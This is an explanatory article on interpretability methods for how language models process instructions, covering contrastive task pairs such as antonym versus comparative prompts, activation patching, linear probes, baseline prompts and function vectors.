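# Contrastive Task Pairs for Studying How Language Models Process Instructions

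## How a language model reads an instruction and how its activations are studied

A contrastive task pair is two tasks with the same queries but different instructions. Given the adjective "hot", for example, a language model should answer "cold" if asked for the antonym and "hotter" if asked for the comparative. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks, use such pairs to find where a model represents its task and how that representation affects the answer. The adjective tasks come from *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) by Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, who also wrote a pair of tasks about animals.

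### From text to next-token scores

A language model given the prompt "Given an adjective, state its antonym. hot" first splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Rare words often need several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a teaching tool for non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which one Llama model splits into four. The prompt about "hot" has roughly ten tokens. The full stop after "antonym" is the last instruction token, written T_inst in formulas, and is the first point at which the model has processed the whole instruction.

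The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token and one layer is an activation, although researchers also use the word for other internal values. Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran their experiments on OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B* lists 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, which are typical dimensions for a small model. A ten-token prompt produces 160 such vectors in this model.

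Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Let x(i, l) stand for the vector of token i after layer l. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in a form that comes to this, leaving out some rescaling steps:

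x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + attention(i, l) + MLP(i, l)

The attention term moves information between tokens. It is a sum over several attention heads, 16 per layer in OLMo 2 1B. Each head computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, then adds up transformed copies of their vectors in proportion to those weights. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the output of one head at token i is:

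sum over all j ≤ i of a(i, j) · x(j, l−1) · W

Here a(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j, and W is a matrix that the model learned in training.

The other term comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. According to Barez and colleagues, attention heads, roughly speaking, route and combine information, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts. For example, heads might carry information about "antonym" to the position of "hot", and MLPs might then produce the opposite, but experiments would need to test this in any given model.

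After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix, the unembedding. The result is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If the model follows the instruction, "cold" gets the highest logit. To produce a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs again.

### Why the order of instruction and query matters

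The sum in the attention formula runs only over tokens up to and including the current one. This restriction, called causal masking, is part of the architecture and holds for every prompt. The vectors at the full stop in "Given an adjective, state its antonym." are therefore the same whether the query that follows is "hot", "tall" or missing, so anything they contain about the task was computed without the query.

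Bigoulaeva and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model might use this arrangement. It could process instructions eagerly, forming a compact representation of the task before it reaches the query. Or it could process them just in time, working out the task together with the query or after it. Causal masking is compatible with both. It guarantees that the full stop's vector does not depend on the query, but that vector may hold nothing useful, because attention heads at the position of "hot" can attend directly to the word "antonym".

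When the content comes before the instruction, the instruction's tokens can draw on the content, but the content's vectors carry no information about the instruction. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used this order in prompts that list some content, such as "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and then name the field to return. In one control, they swapped activations at content tokens between two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and no answer changed at any layer. But identical content at the start of two prompts produces identical activations, so the swap replaced each vector with itself. The result could hardly have been different, so it gives little information about whether a token's position matters.

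### Base models, SFT and DPO

Models also differ in how much they have been trained on instructions. A base model has learned to predict the next token of a very large body of text (4 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 1B), so it may continue an instruction with another instruction instead of an answer. Developers usually train it further.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and trains the model to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, describes both steps. The SFT data for the 1B model contained 866,138 prompts. For DPO, the team collected answers from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o rate them on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction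 following. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and the team drew the rejected one from the rest. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, rewarding only answers that a program could verify.

The small model made large gains in instruction following. On IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether the model followed each instruction, OLMo 2 1B scored 50.5 after SFT, 67.1 after DPO and 70.1 after the final stage. The 7B model scored 66.9, 73.0 and 72.3 at the same stages.

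OLMo 2 base models were trained on some instruction data before any SFT. Their developers gave them a second round of pretraining on selected data, and FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions, made up 16.6% of the 50-billion-token mix for the 7B model. Ai2 lists instruction data in the 1B model's mix as well. If a base model turns out to represent tasks much as its fine-tuned versions do, this earlier training is one possible reason.

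The OLMo 2 developers' paper, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, describes DPO as the phase after SFT, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a later study that used the same models, lists the 1B versions as a chain from base to SFT to DPO and onwards. This contradicts Bigoulaeva and colleagues, who chose OLMo 2 partly because, in their account, its DPO model had not gone through SFT, which would allow a clean comparison of the two methods. Because the DPO model was trained from the SFT model, comparing them shows what DPO adds to SFT but cannot separate the effect of DPO alone from that of SFT alone.

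### Activation patching

To find out which activations matter for an answer, researchers copy some of them from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes. This is activation patching. The run that supplies the activations uses the donor prompt, and the run that takes them in uses the receiving prompt. Adapted to the adjective "hot", the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend looks like this:

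1. Run the donor prompt, "Given an adjective, state its antonym. hot", and save the activations. The expected answer is "cold".
2. Run the receiving prompt, "Given an adjective, state its comparative form. hot", without any change. The expected answer is "hotter".
3. Run the receiving prompt again. When the computation has finished layer 5, say, replace the vector at the full stop with the donor's vector from the full stop at layer 5. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
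4. Compare the logits of "cold" and "hotter" with those from step 2.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

Barez and colleagues define the effect of a patch as M(unpatched run) − M(patched run), where M is a number computed from the output, such as the logit of the correct answer. The choice of M can change the conclusion.

Because of causal masking, the patch in step 3 doesn't change any token before the full stop, so later layers can still use the words "comparative form". The vector at "hot" could also have collected information from the original full stop over five layers. If the answer stays "hotter", the donor's full stop may still have held the antonym task and been outweighed by the rest of the prompt.

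Because the instruction comes first, the donor's full stop precedes "hot", so its vector cannot contain the result of looking up the opposite of "hot". If the answer changes to "cold", the vector must have changed what the model did with the query. Other patches are harder to interpret because the copied vector may already contain the answer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the donor prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the receiving prompt is about the Colosseum. Copying the layer-20 vector at "Tower" changes the predicted city from Rome to Paris. But when they applied the unembedding directly to that vector, "France" already ranked first and "Paris" third, so the patch probably carried something close to the answer.

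The direction of the copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patches that restore a behaviour in a run that lacked it from patches that break a behaviour in a run that had it. Restoring tests whether the copied activations are sufficient, and breaking tests whether the original activations were necessary. The two tests can give different results when an answer depends on two components. If the answer needs both, restoring only one does not bring it back, but breaking either one removes it. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking only one has no effect.

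In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) describe a further limit of patching one place at a time. If patching one attention head moves a logit difference by 0.5, the experiment usually cannot show that the head would still contribute 0.5 after a change in an earlier head. They tested this on two connected heads in GPT-2 small, a much-studied older model, and the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Treating the head's contribution as fixed therefore worked well there, but they call the result exploratory, and it concerns a single connection in a single small model.

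### Why a linear probe is weaker evidence

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise some property from activations. To check whether the vectors at the full stop distinguish antonym instructions from comparative ones, a researcher collects many of these vectors, labels each with its task, and fits a matrix W and a vector b so that softmax(W·h + b) predicts the label of a vector h. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on vectors that were not in its training data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues did this with 200 rewordings of each instruction and got more than 98% accuracy for every task.

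Such a result shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use what a probe finds, and that the probe may have detected something merely correlated with the property. With instructions, a probe could succeed by detecting a lingering trace of the word "antonym". Probes also need a baseline, since a flexible classifier can fit meaningless patterns. One option is to train a second probe on random labels and measure how much better the real one does.

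Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a probe relies on overlap with those that affect the model's answer. They studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as the model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer falsely. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into many simpler features, they ranked features by how strongly the probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing the shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more than removing the shared features did.

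Other studies have found similar gaps between what can be read from a model's activations and what affects its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that category relations were often readable from the activations of Qwen3 14B, but the directions that encoded them had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in an image model that counts objects, where some middle-layer activations influenced the count although a probe could barely read it from them.

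Patching avoids this problem because the researcher intervenes. The model and the receiving prompt stay the same and only the copied activation differs, so any change in the output must come from that activation. It remains uncertain which part of the activation caused the change. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a donor prompt in Italian locates activations related to language, and patching from one about the Louvre locates activations related to the landmark. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates the choice of which fact to recall. In each case, patching traces the difference between the two prompts and misses whatever they have in common.

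Two instructions for the same query usually differ in more than the task. "State its antonym" and "state its comparative form" use different words, may split into different numbers of tokens, and call for answers in different grammatical forms. Patching activations at the full stop copies the effects of all these differences at once. Contrastive task pairs, with the right controls, are a way to work out which differences inside the model come from the task and which come from the rest of the prompt.

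## What a contrastive task pair is: the adjective and animal prompts

The two tasks in a contrastive pair use the same list of queries but different instructions, and the correct answer to each query depends on the instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues, who presented their study at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, chose this design so that the prompts would differ as little as possible apart from the instruction.

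When both prompts in a pair end in the same query, such as "hot", the query can't cause differences in the model's activations. If a researcher instead compared a prompt asking for the antonym of "hot" with one asking for the colour of a crow, the activations would differ partly because "hot" is an adjective and "crow" is an animal.

### The four instructions

The table gives the instructions in their original wording. The queries and answers are only illustrations.

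| Task | Instruction | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | "Given an adjective, state its comparative form." | hot | hotter |
| Antonym | "Given an adjective, state its antonym." | hot | cold |
| Typical colour | "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color." | crow | black |
| Ability to fly | "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." | crow | yes |

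Bigoulaeva and colleagues generated about 200 samples per task with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and checked each one by hand. Tasks without a single correct answer are harder to check. "Hot" has one comparative, but its antonym could be "cold", "cool" or "freezing". Similarly, a dog has no typical colour. The patching experiments measured the score of only one correct answer per query, so a model that preferred "cool" to "cold" would score lower even though it had followed the instruction.

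They ran the tasks on the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2. The ACL version of their paper describes the DPO model as built from the SFT model, which matches the OLMo 2 developers' account.

In every prompt, the query follows the complete instruction, so researchers can change the query without changing the instruction. Many everyday requests mix the two, as in "Can a crow fly?", where the animal is in the middle of the question. Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that such mixing is common and that their own instructions are fairly simple.

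They also used four tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models: interpreting metaphors, deciding whether a reply means yes or no, counting objects and recognising sarcasm. These tasks do not form contrastive pairs because each has its own queries, but they can show whether a finding extends to other instructions.

### What each pair holds fixed

The two pairs are not equally well matched. In the table below, a slash separates the two tasks of a pair.

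| | Comparative / antonym | Colour / ability to fly |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Same adjective | Same animal |
| Opening of the instruction | Same six words but for the last: "its comparative" / "its antonym" | Same four words, ending in "state" |
| Words in the instruction | 7 / 6 | 9 / 14 |
| Sentences | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Key words | "comparative form" / "antonym" | "most typical associated color" / "can fly" |
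| Part of speech of the answer | Comparative adjective / plain adjective | Colour word / "yes" or "no" |
| Range of correct answers | Usually one per adjective / often several per adjective | A small set of colours / two words |
| Instruction contains the answer | No / no | No / yes |

The adjective pair is more closely matched because its instructions have nearly the same length and structure, and both answers are adjectives. But a model can produce most of "hotter" by copying "hot" from the query, whereas it cannot produce "cold" this way. Some comparatives, such as those of "beautiful" and "careful", also begin with "more", so a researcher who scores only the first token of the answer cannot tell whether the model used the adjective at all.

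The animal instructions differ in almost every respect. The last instruction token is at position 10 in the colour prompt and position 19 in the flying prompt. The flying instruction is complete after its first sentence, at position 11, and the second sentence only sets the answer format by giving the two possible answers, "yes" and "no". An activation that only made these two words more likely would raise the score of "yes" for a crow, even though it carried no information about flight.

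### Operations, arguments and ways of answering

The adjective instructions call for two operations on one input, antonym("hot") and comparative("hot"). A related design keeps the operation and changes its argument. In the prompts of Pola and Balasubramanian that ask for one field of a record, only the name of the field changes:

lookup(record, "glyph") = "sigma"

lookup(record, "fruit") = "orange"

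Patching traces only what differs between two prompts, so here it can show where the model uses the field's name, but not how it represents the lookup operation.

Pola and Balasubramanian followed three rules in writing their prompts. Each prompt contains all the information needed for the answer, a small change to the instruction switches the answer to a known alternative, and the tokens of the two instructions line up. The adjective and animal pairs follow the second rule but not always the other two. A model has to know from its training that "cold" is the opposite of "hot", and the two animal instructions differ in length. However, these pairs cover questions about stored knowledge, which Pola and Balasubramanian left out. Pola and Balasubramanian note that having to recall facts might change where in the model an instruction takes effect.

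The line between operation and argument is not always clear. In another of their datasets, the model returns the first or last letter of a word, so "moonlight" gives "m" or "t". This could be one operation, returning the letter at a given position, with the position as its argument, or two operations, "return the first letter" and "return the last letter". Even the adjective tasks could be one operation, applying a named relation to a word, with "antonym" or "comparative" as the argument. These are human descriptions, and only an experiment could show whether any of them matches what a model does.

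An instruction can also change how the model answers without changing which answer is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gave two models the same question under two instructions, one to reason step by step and one to give only the answer. The researchers copied activations from the step-by-step run into the last token of the answer-only prompt and checked whether the model then answered correctly. Because both prompts have the same correct answer, this patch can change whether the model answers correctly, but it cannot switch the output from one task's correct answer to the other's.

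### A rule shown by examples: off-by-one addition

Researchers can also convey a task through examples instead of stating it. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which every sum is one too high. A prompt for ordinary addition reads "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=", and its partner reads "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". Both prompts end with the same query, but the correct answer is 6 for the first and 7 for the second.

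All six models in the study learned the rule to some extent and did better with more examples. On sums of single-digit numbers, Google's Gemma-2 9B reached 33% accuracy with four examples and 86% with sixteen. Ye and colleagues then ran both prompts through this model and replaced the outputs of six attention heads in the off-by-one run with the same heads' outputs from the ordinary run. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

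Ye and colleagues propose that in an example such as "1+1=3", the model computes 2 as the likely next token, and heads that attend to the preceding token register the discrepancy when "3" follows instead. At the final equals sign, they suggest, the six heads attend back to the answers in the examples and add the "+1" to the ordinary sum. To test this, they added the outputs of these heads and three weaker ones to a run in which the model only had to repeat a number, as in "2=2, 3=". The combined outputs favoured the next number up, here 4. Individual heads contributed different parts of the effect. For instance, one raised the score of the next number, and another lowered the score of the original number.

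Like the prompts in an instruction pair, these prompts match closely and share a query. But they never state the rule, so they have no last instruction token. The model has to infer the rule from the answers to all the examples. Its competence therefore depends on how many examples the researcher provides.

Ye and colleagues also tested other task pairs, including one that contrasts ordinary addition with addition in base 8. The query 52+17 gives 69 in base 10 and 71 in base 8, but 60+16 gives 76 in both, so a model that answers 76 could be following either rule. Researchers should therefore check that the two tasks give different answers for every query.

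*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) used the reverse arrangement, keeping the task and query the same but conveying the task by either an instruction or examples. The only text the two prompts shared was the final query. Instructions and examples mostly engaged different attention heads, which is a reason to present both tasks in a contrastive pair the same way. If one prompt used an instruction and the other used examples, that alone could explain a difference in the heads.

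### From different activations to a task computation

Suppose that the activations at the full stop differ between the antonym prompt and the comparative prompt. A researcher would like to conclude that the difference comes from the model's computation of the task. The observation alone cannot support this, because different texts almost always produce different activations. "State its antonym" and "give its antonym" would differ too. The conclusion depends on five premises:

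1. Both runs have the same query.
2. The model can perform both tasks.
3. The instructions differ only in the task.
4. The answers differ only because of the task.
5. The effects of different parts of the model are separable.

By design, both prompts in a pair have the same query. This makes no difference at the full stop, where causal masking already keeps the query from affecting the activations. But if the vectors at "hot" differ between the two runs, the difference must come from the text before it. In the animal pair, that text also differs in length, so "crow" comes nine tokens later in the flying prompt than in the colour prompt.

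Competence matters because a model that cannot produce antonyms may have no representation of the antonym task. The comparison would then be between the comparative task and something unknown. Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured competence by exact matches with the expected answer and by instructional accuracy, the share of answers that are of the kind the instruction asks for, correct or not. Instructional accuracy was above 50% for most models and tasks.

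That threshold is low for a pair, because a model that follows each instruction on half of the queries might never follow both on the same query. If it follows each instruction on 80% of the queries, it follows both on at least 60%. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping only the queries that the model answers correctly under both instructions, although this selects for easy ones.

Strictly speaking, the instructions in both pairs differ in more than the task. The experiment can show that something in the instruction changed the model's processing, but the cause could be the task, the word "antonym" or the length of the sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploratory patching, because they help narrow down what each component responds to. To confirm a hypothesis, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis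 covers. By this standard, the adjective pair is better for exploration. Confirming that an activation represents the antonym task would require many different wordings of the instruction.

Even if two instructions were perfectly matched, differences between their answers could affect the comparison. For example, some part of the model might raise the scores of all comparatives and so behave differently in the two runs. This difference could be part of how the model represents the task, or it could come from a later step that only selects a word form. The problem is greatest in the late layers at the final token, where the activations may already contain the answer. Comparing "black" with "yes" makes the problem worse because these words differ in much more than the question they answer.

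Separability assumes that each part of the model contributes independently of the others. This was nearly true of the two heads that Kadu and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that patching two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A map of single-layer effects can therefore understate a layer's importance, even when the prompts match perfectly.

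### Whether a model divides tasks as people do

All five premises assume that "the antonym task" and "the comparative task" are distinct units in the model as well as in the experimenter's plan. Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since they drew the distinction themselves and a model may not treat tasks as different just because their instructions differ. They suggest instead choosing pairs by the model's own measure of similarity, such as the distance between its representations of individual samples. But if researchers select tasks because their representations lie far apart, they can no longer count that separation as a finding.

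In the base-8 experiment, for example, the label did not fit what the model was doing. Ye and colleagues gave the model 32 examples of base-8 addition and then sorted its answers by how much the ordinary base-10 sum needed correcting. The model got 93 of 100 sums right when no correction was needed, 14 when only the last digit needed changing, and 16 when both digits did. It was mostly doing ordinary addition, with occasional adjustments. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy might have thought it had partly learned base 8.

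A single task can also involve several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits, which are small parts of a model that reproduce its behaviour on a task when the researcher disables the rest. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(nothing)) / (M(full model) − M(nothing))

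Here M is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of an alternative, and "nothing" stands for the model with every component disabled. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1.

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. They then tested whether the circuits for two variants of the same task could replace each other. Across three models, both circuits could replace each other in only 43 of 136 comparisons. In 86, the replacement worked in one direction, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. In the remaining 7, it failed in both directions. The results varied by task, and for completing a repeated sequence, the circuits were interchangeable in all nine comparisons.

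In one of the tasks, the prompt lists objects in boxes and the model has to name the object in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Only the argument had changed, so changing the argument can also change which parts of a model carry out the same operation.

Averaging over many prompts can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mixture of addition problems and box problems. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and you cannot tell from these scores that it combines two mechanisms. But a circuit found using addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The adjective tasks might contain a similar mixture, because English forms some comparatives with an ending, as in "hotter", and others with a separate word,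 as in "more careful". A model could handle these in different ways, and an average over 100 adjectives would not show it.

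## Choosing the prompt to compare against

A contrastive task pair provides one comparison, between the antonym prompt and the comparative prompt. Many experiments instead compare an instructed prompt with one that contains no task. The prompt that the instructed prompt is compared against is called the baseline prompt, and the meaning of a measured difference depends on what the baseline contains.

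### Four baselines for one adjective

Suppose the instructed prompt is "Given an adjective, state its antonym. hot". The table lists four possible baselines. The unrelated sentence in the table is only an example.

| Baseline | Prompt | What the difference can include |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | "hot" | The antonym task, the topic of adjectives, the presence of a request, the wording and the extra length |
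| Filler token | One meaningless token, then "hot" | Nearly the same, plus any effect of the filler itself |
| Unrelated text | "The parish lies beside the river. hot" | The antonym task, the topic of adjectives, the presence of a request and the wording |
| Partner task's instruction | "Given an adjective, state its comparative form. hot" | The antonym task, the comparative task and the differences in wording |

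Given only "hot", a model might continue with "dog" or "water". Almost any request about adjectives would make other adjectives, including "cold", more likely. If the baseline is "hot" alone, an attention head that signals only that the answer should be an adjective would therefore look like part of the antonym task. It would not look that way if the baseline were the comparative prompt, because the head does the same thing on the antonym and comparative prompts.

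The partner prompt can also cancel out steps that the task requires. For example, a model might produce an antonym using a general step, such as preparing to change an adjective, followed by a more specific one. If the partner prompt also triggers the general step, that step would disappear from the comparison even though the model needs it to produce "cold".

A rough sum shows how this works. Suppose that the activation at the final token were made up of separate parts:

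h(antonym prompt) = query + request + adjectives + antonym + wording

Subtracting the activation for "hot" alone leaves everything except the query. Subtracting the activation for the comparative prompt leaves (antonym − comparative) plus the difference in wording. If a researcher adds this difference to another run and the model gives more antonyms, the cause could be the push towards antonyms or the push away from comparatives. Comparing each task separately with a neutral prompt would help distinguish the two. Real activations may not divide this neatly, so the sum is only a guide to what a baseline can remove.

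The prompt "hot" has no full stop before the query, so there is nowhere to patch in the activation from the last instruction token. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore put a filler token before the query and patched the activation in there.

But a filler is not necessarily neutral. In the 1B base model, patching layers 1 and 14 together raised the average reciprocal rank of the correct antonym by 0.16 compared with the filler run, yet every patch of one or two layers lowered that antonym's average logit by at least 5.4. The logits of competing tokens probably fell even further, which would mean that the filler run had given high logits to many tokens. In the SFT model, the best patch raised the antonym's logit by 1.73. Someone comparing only these logits might conclude that the instruction state helps the SFT model and harms the base model, when the two models may simply respond differently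 to the filler. Bigoulaeva and colleagues relied mainly on reciprocal rank because an unusually large activation can raise the logits of all tokens together.

### Function vectors and shuffled examples

Researchers studying tasks taught by examples had already needed an uninformative prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry such a task to the final token. A prompt for the antonym task might read "old: young, dark: light, hot:". Their baseline kept the same words but shuffled the answers, as in "old: light, dark: young, hot:", so the examples no longer showed a consistent relationship.

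For the antonym task, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run many correct antonym prompts, keeping those the model answers correctly, and compute each head's average output at the final token.
2. Run a shuffled prompt and record the probability of the correct answer, here "cold".
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1.
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the probability in step 3.

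The result is the head's causal indirect effect, or CIE. If ā is the head's average output on correct antonym prompts, then:

CIE(head) = P(cold | shuffled prompt, head output := ā) − P(cold | shuffled prompt)

Todd and colleagues averaged this effect over prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the highest scores. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of the 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

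v(antonym) = sum of ā over the selected heads

To use the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the final token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model. The new prompt might be "hot" with no examples.

They tested this on six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and translation into French, and scored only the queries that the model could answer when given ten correct examples. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy. The middle row shows a simpler method that adds the average of the whole activation at one layer instead of the outputs of selected heads.

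| | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Average activation | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

The first row shows that shuffled examples still convey the answer format and the kind of word expected. In the antonym task, all the shuffled answers are still possible antonyms. In a capitalisation task, every shuffled answer would still begin with a capital letter, so a model could guess the rule. Todd and colleagues acknowledge that models can work out some tasks from incorrect examples. The shuffled baseline is therefore good at finding heads that contribute the relationship between query and answer, but a head that contributes only the answer format may score low because the prompt already supplies the format.

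The choice of baseline can affect the conclusion of a comparison. The simpler vector raised accuracy by 40 percentage points with shuffled examples but by only 4 with no examples, while the function vector added about 52 points in both cases. A researcher who had tested the two methods only on shuffled prompts would have found a modest difference between them and missed that the simpler vector hardly works without examples.

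Random shuffling can also favour a particular task by accident. This is easy to avoid with visual relations, because there are few possible tasks. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) describes a baseline with four image-text examples, in which each of the relations "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" appears exactly once. The examples still show that the task is about spatial relations, but they don't favour any one relation. Most studies use random shuffling, which is simpler. For instance, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads with randomly shuffled answers on 37 language tasks.

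The shuffled prompt helps to select the heads, but its activations are not subtracted from the function vector. Each ā is an ordinary average, so the vector includes everything the selected heads output on the correct prompts, whether or not it relates to the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when they came from prompts in different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A function vector can therefore make a model perform a task even if it doesn't represent that task alone.

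### Three baselines for instructions

An instruction contains no answers to shuffle, so Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted function vectors to instructions by replacing the instruction with other text. They tried three kinds of replacement, shown below with their examples for the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term".

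| Baseline | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Token sequence | "cabbage(path_info ===" | Length, and the probability of each token |
| Real text | "Based in Toledo ," | Approximate length and overall probability |
| Another task's instruction | "Change to past state" | Approximate length and overall probability |

The probability here is the one that the model itself assigns to the text. For an instruction made up of tokens w1 to wL, it is:

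P(instruction) = P(w1) · P(w2 | w1) · … · P(wL | w1, …, wL−1)

The baseline needs to be about as predictable as the instruction because a strange sentence and an ordinary one can affect a model differently even if neither contains a task. If the baseline were much less predictable, heads that respond to unexpected text could be mistaken for heads that process instructions.

Davidson and colleagues built a token sequence by working through the instruction one token at a time. At each position, they looked for tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability, given the new sequence so far, as it had assigned to the original token. They started with a margin of 0.1 in log-probability, widened it until at least one token qualified, and then picked at random from those that did. The result is gibberish with the same length as the instruction and about the same probability at each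 position.

Real text avoids this problem. The researchers collected about 65,000 passage openings from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, for each model. For each instruction, they took at least 100 passages of roughly the same length and chose the ones closest to it in probability. The chosen passages read like normal English, but a passage can match the instruction's overall probability even if its surprising words are in different places.

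They chose the instructions for other tasks in the same way, by length and probability, so some were much closer to the original task than others. A baseline for "Spanish equivalent for this English term" was "Convert English term to German equivalent", which is almost a contrastive partner because it changes only the target language. A baseline for "Select the word that is not a noun" was "Find the odd one out among these words". If only one word in the list is not a noun, both instructions call for the same answer, so this baseline reveals the task. A researcher who uses another task's instruction needs to check whether it calls for the same answers, as well as how it is worded.

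Davidson and colleagues point out that the three baselines isolate different things. Comparing an instruction against random tokens or Wikipedia text, which contain no task, helps to find the parts of the model that respond to having a task at all. Comparing it against another task's instruction helps to find the parts that are specific to this task. They still averaged the head scores over all three baselines because the highest-scoring heads were fairly similar, although one baseline gave different results from the other two. The vectors they then tested therefore reflect a mixture of both comparisons.

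### How well the instruction vectors worked

Davidson and colleagues used 50 datasets from the earlier work on function vectors, leaving out some classification tasks whose answer format a short instruction might not convey. They showed Llama-3.1-405B examples of each task and asked it to write instructions. It wrote ten at a time, in 20 rounds, once with a request for short instructions and once without a limit on length. The short instructions had at most 16 tokens. For each task and each of 12 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, the researchers kept the five short instructions and the five without a length limit that gave the highest accuracy.

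Choosing the best five makes it more likely that the model understood the task, but the vectors describe instructions that suited that model. The choice mattered most for the models with the lowest accuracy. Llama-3.2 1B, for example, averaged 63% with the best instruction for each task and 55% across the best five.

For each task, the researchers averaged the heads' outputs over 100 successful prompts, 20 per instruction, and measured indirect effects on 25 baseline prompts. They did this for both lengths and all three baselines, averaged the six sets of scores, and kept the top 20 heads. They then added the resulting vector to a prompt containing only the query.

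Adding the vector raised zero-shot accuracy, measured here without examples or an instruction, from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. With a written instruction, the fine-tuned 3B and 8B Llama models scored 83% and 85%, so the vector recovered much of the benefit of an instruction but not all of it. The base 8B Llama model gained less, partly because a third of the way through the model was a poor place to add the vector.

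Davidson and colleagues also compared the training stages of OLMo 2 7B. With a written instruction, the base, SFT and DPO versions were almost equally accurate, at 82%, 84% and 83%. But vectors taken from the SFT version worked better than those from the base model, and vectors from the DPO version worked better still. So how well a model performs a task doesn't determine how well this method can extract a vector for it. The base model could evidently use task vectors that the method could not extract from it. When the researchers added vectors from the fully trained version to the base model, its accuracy came close to that of the fully trained version with the same vectors.

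The researchers found the heads by comparing instructions with a baseline of other text of the same length, but tested the vectors on a query with no text before it. Davidson and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason why instruction vectors did less well in this test than vectors made from examples did in their own test. The instruction vectors also did worse when the researchers added them to prompts with shuffled examples. A vector's success rate therefore depends on both the vector and the prompt it is added to.

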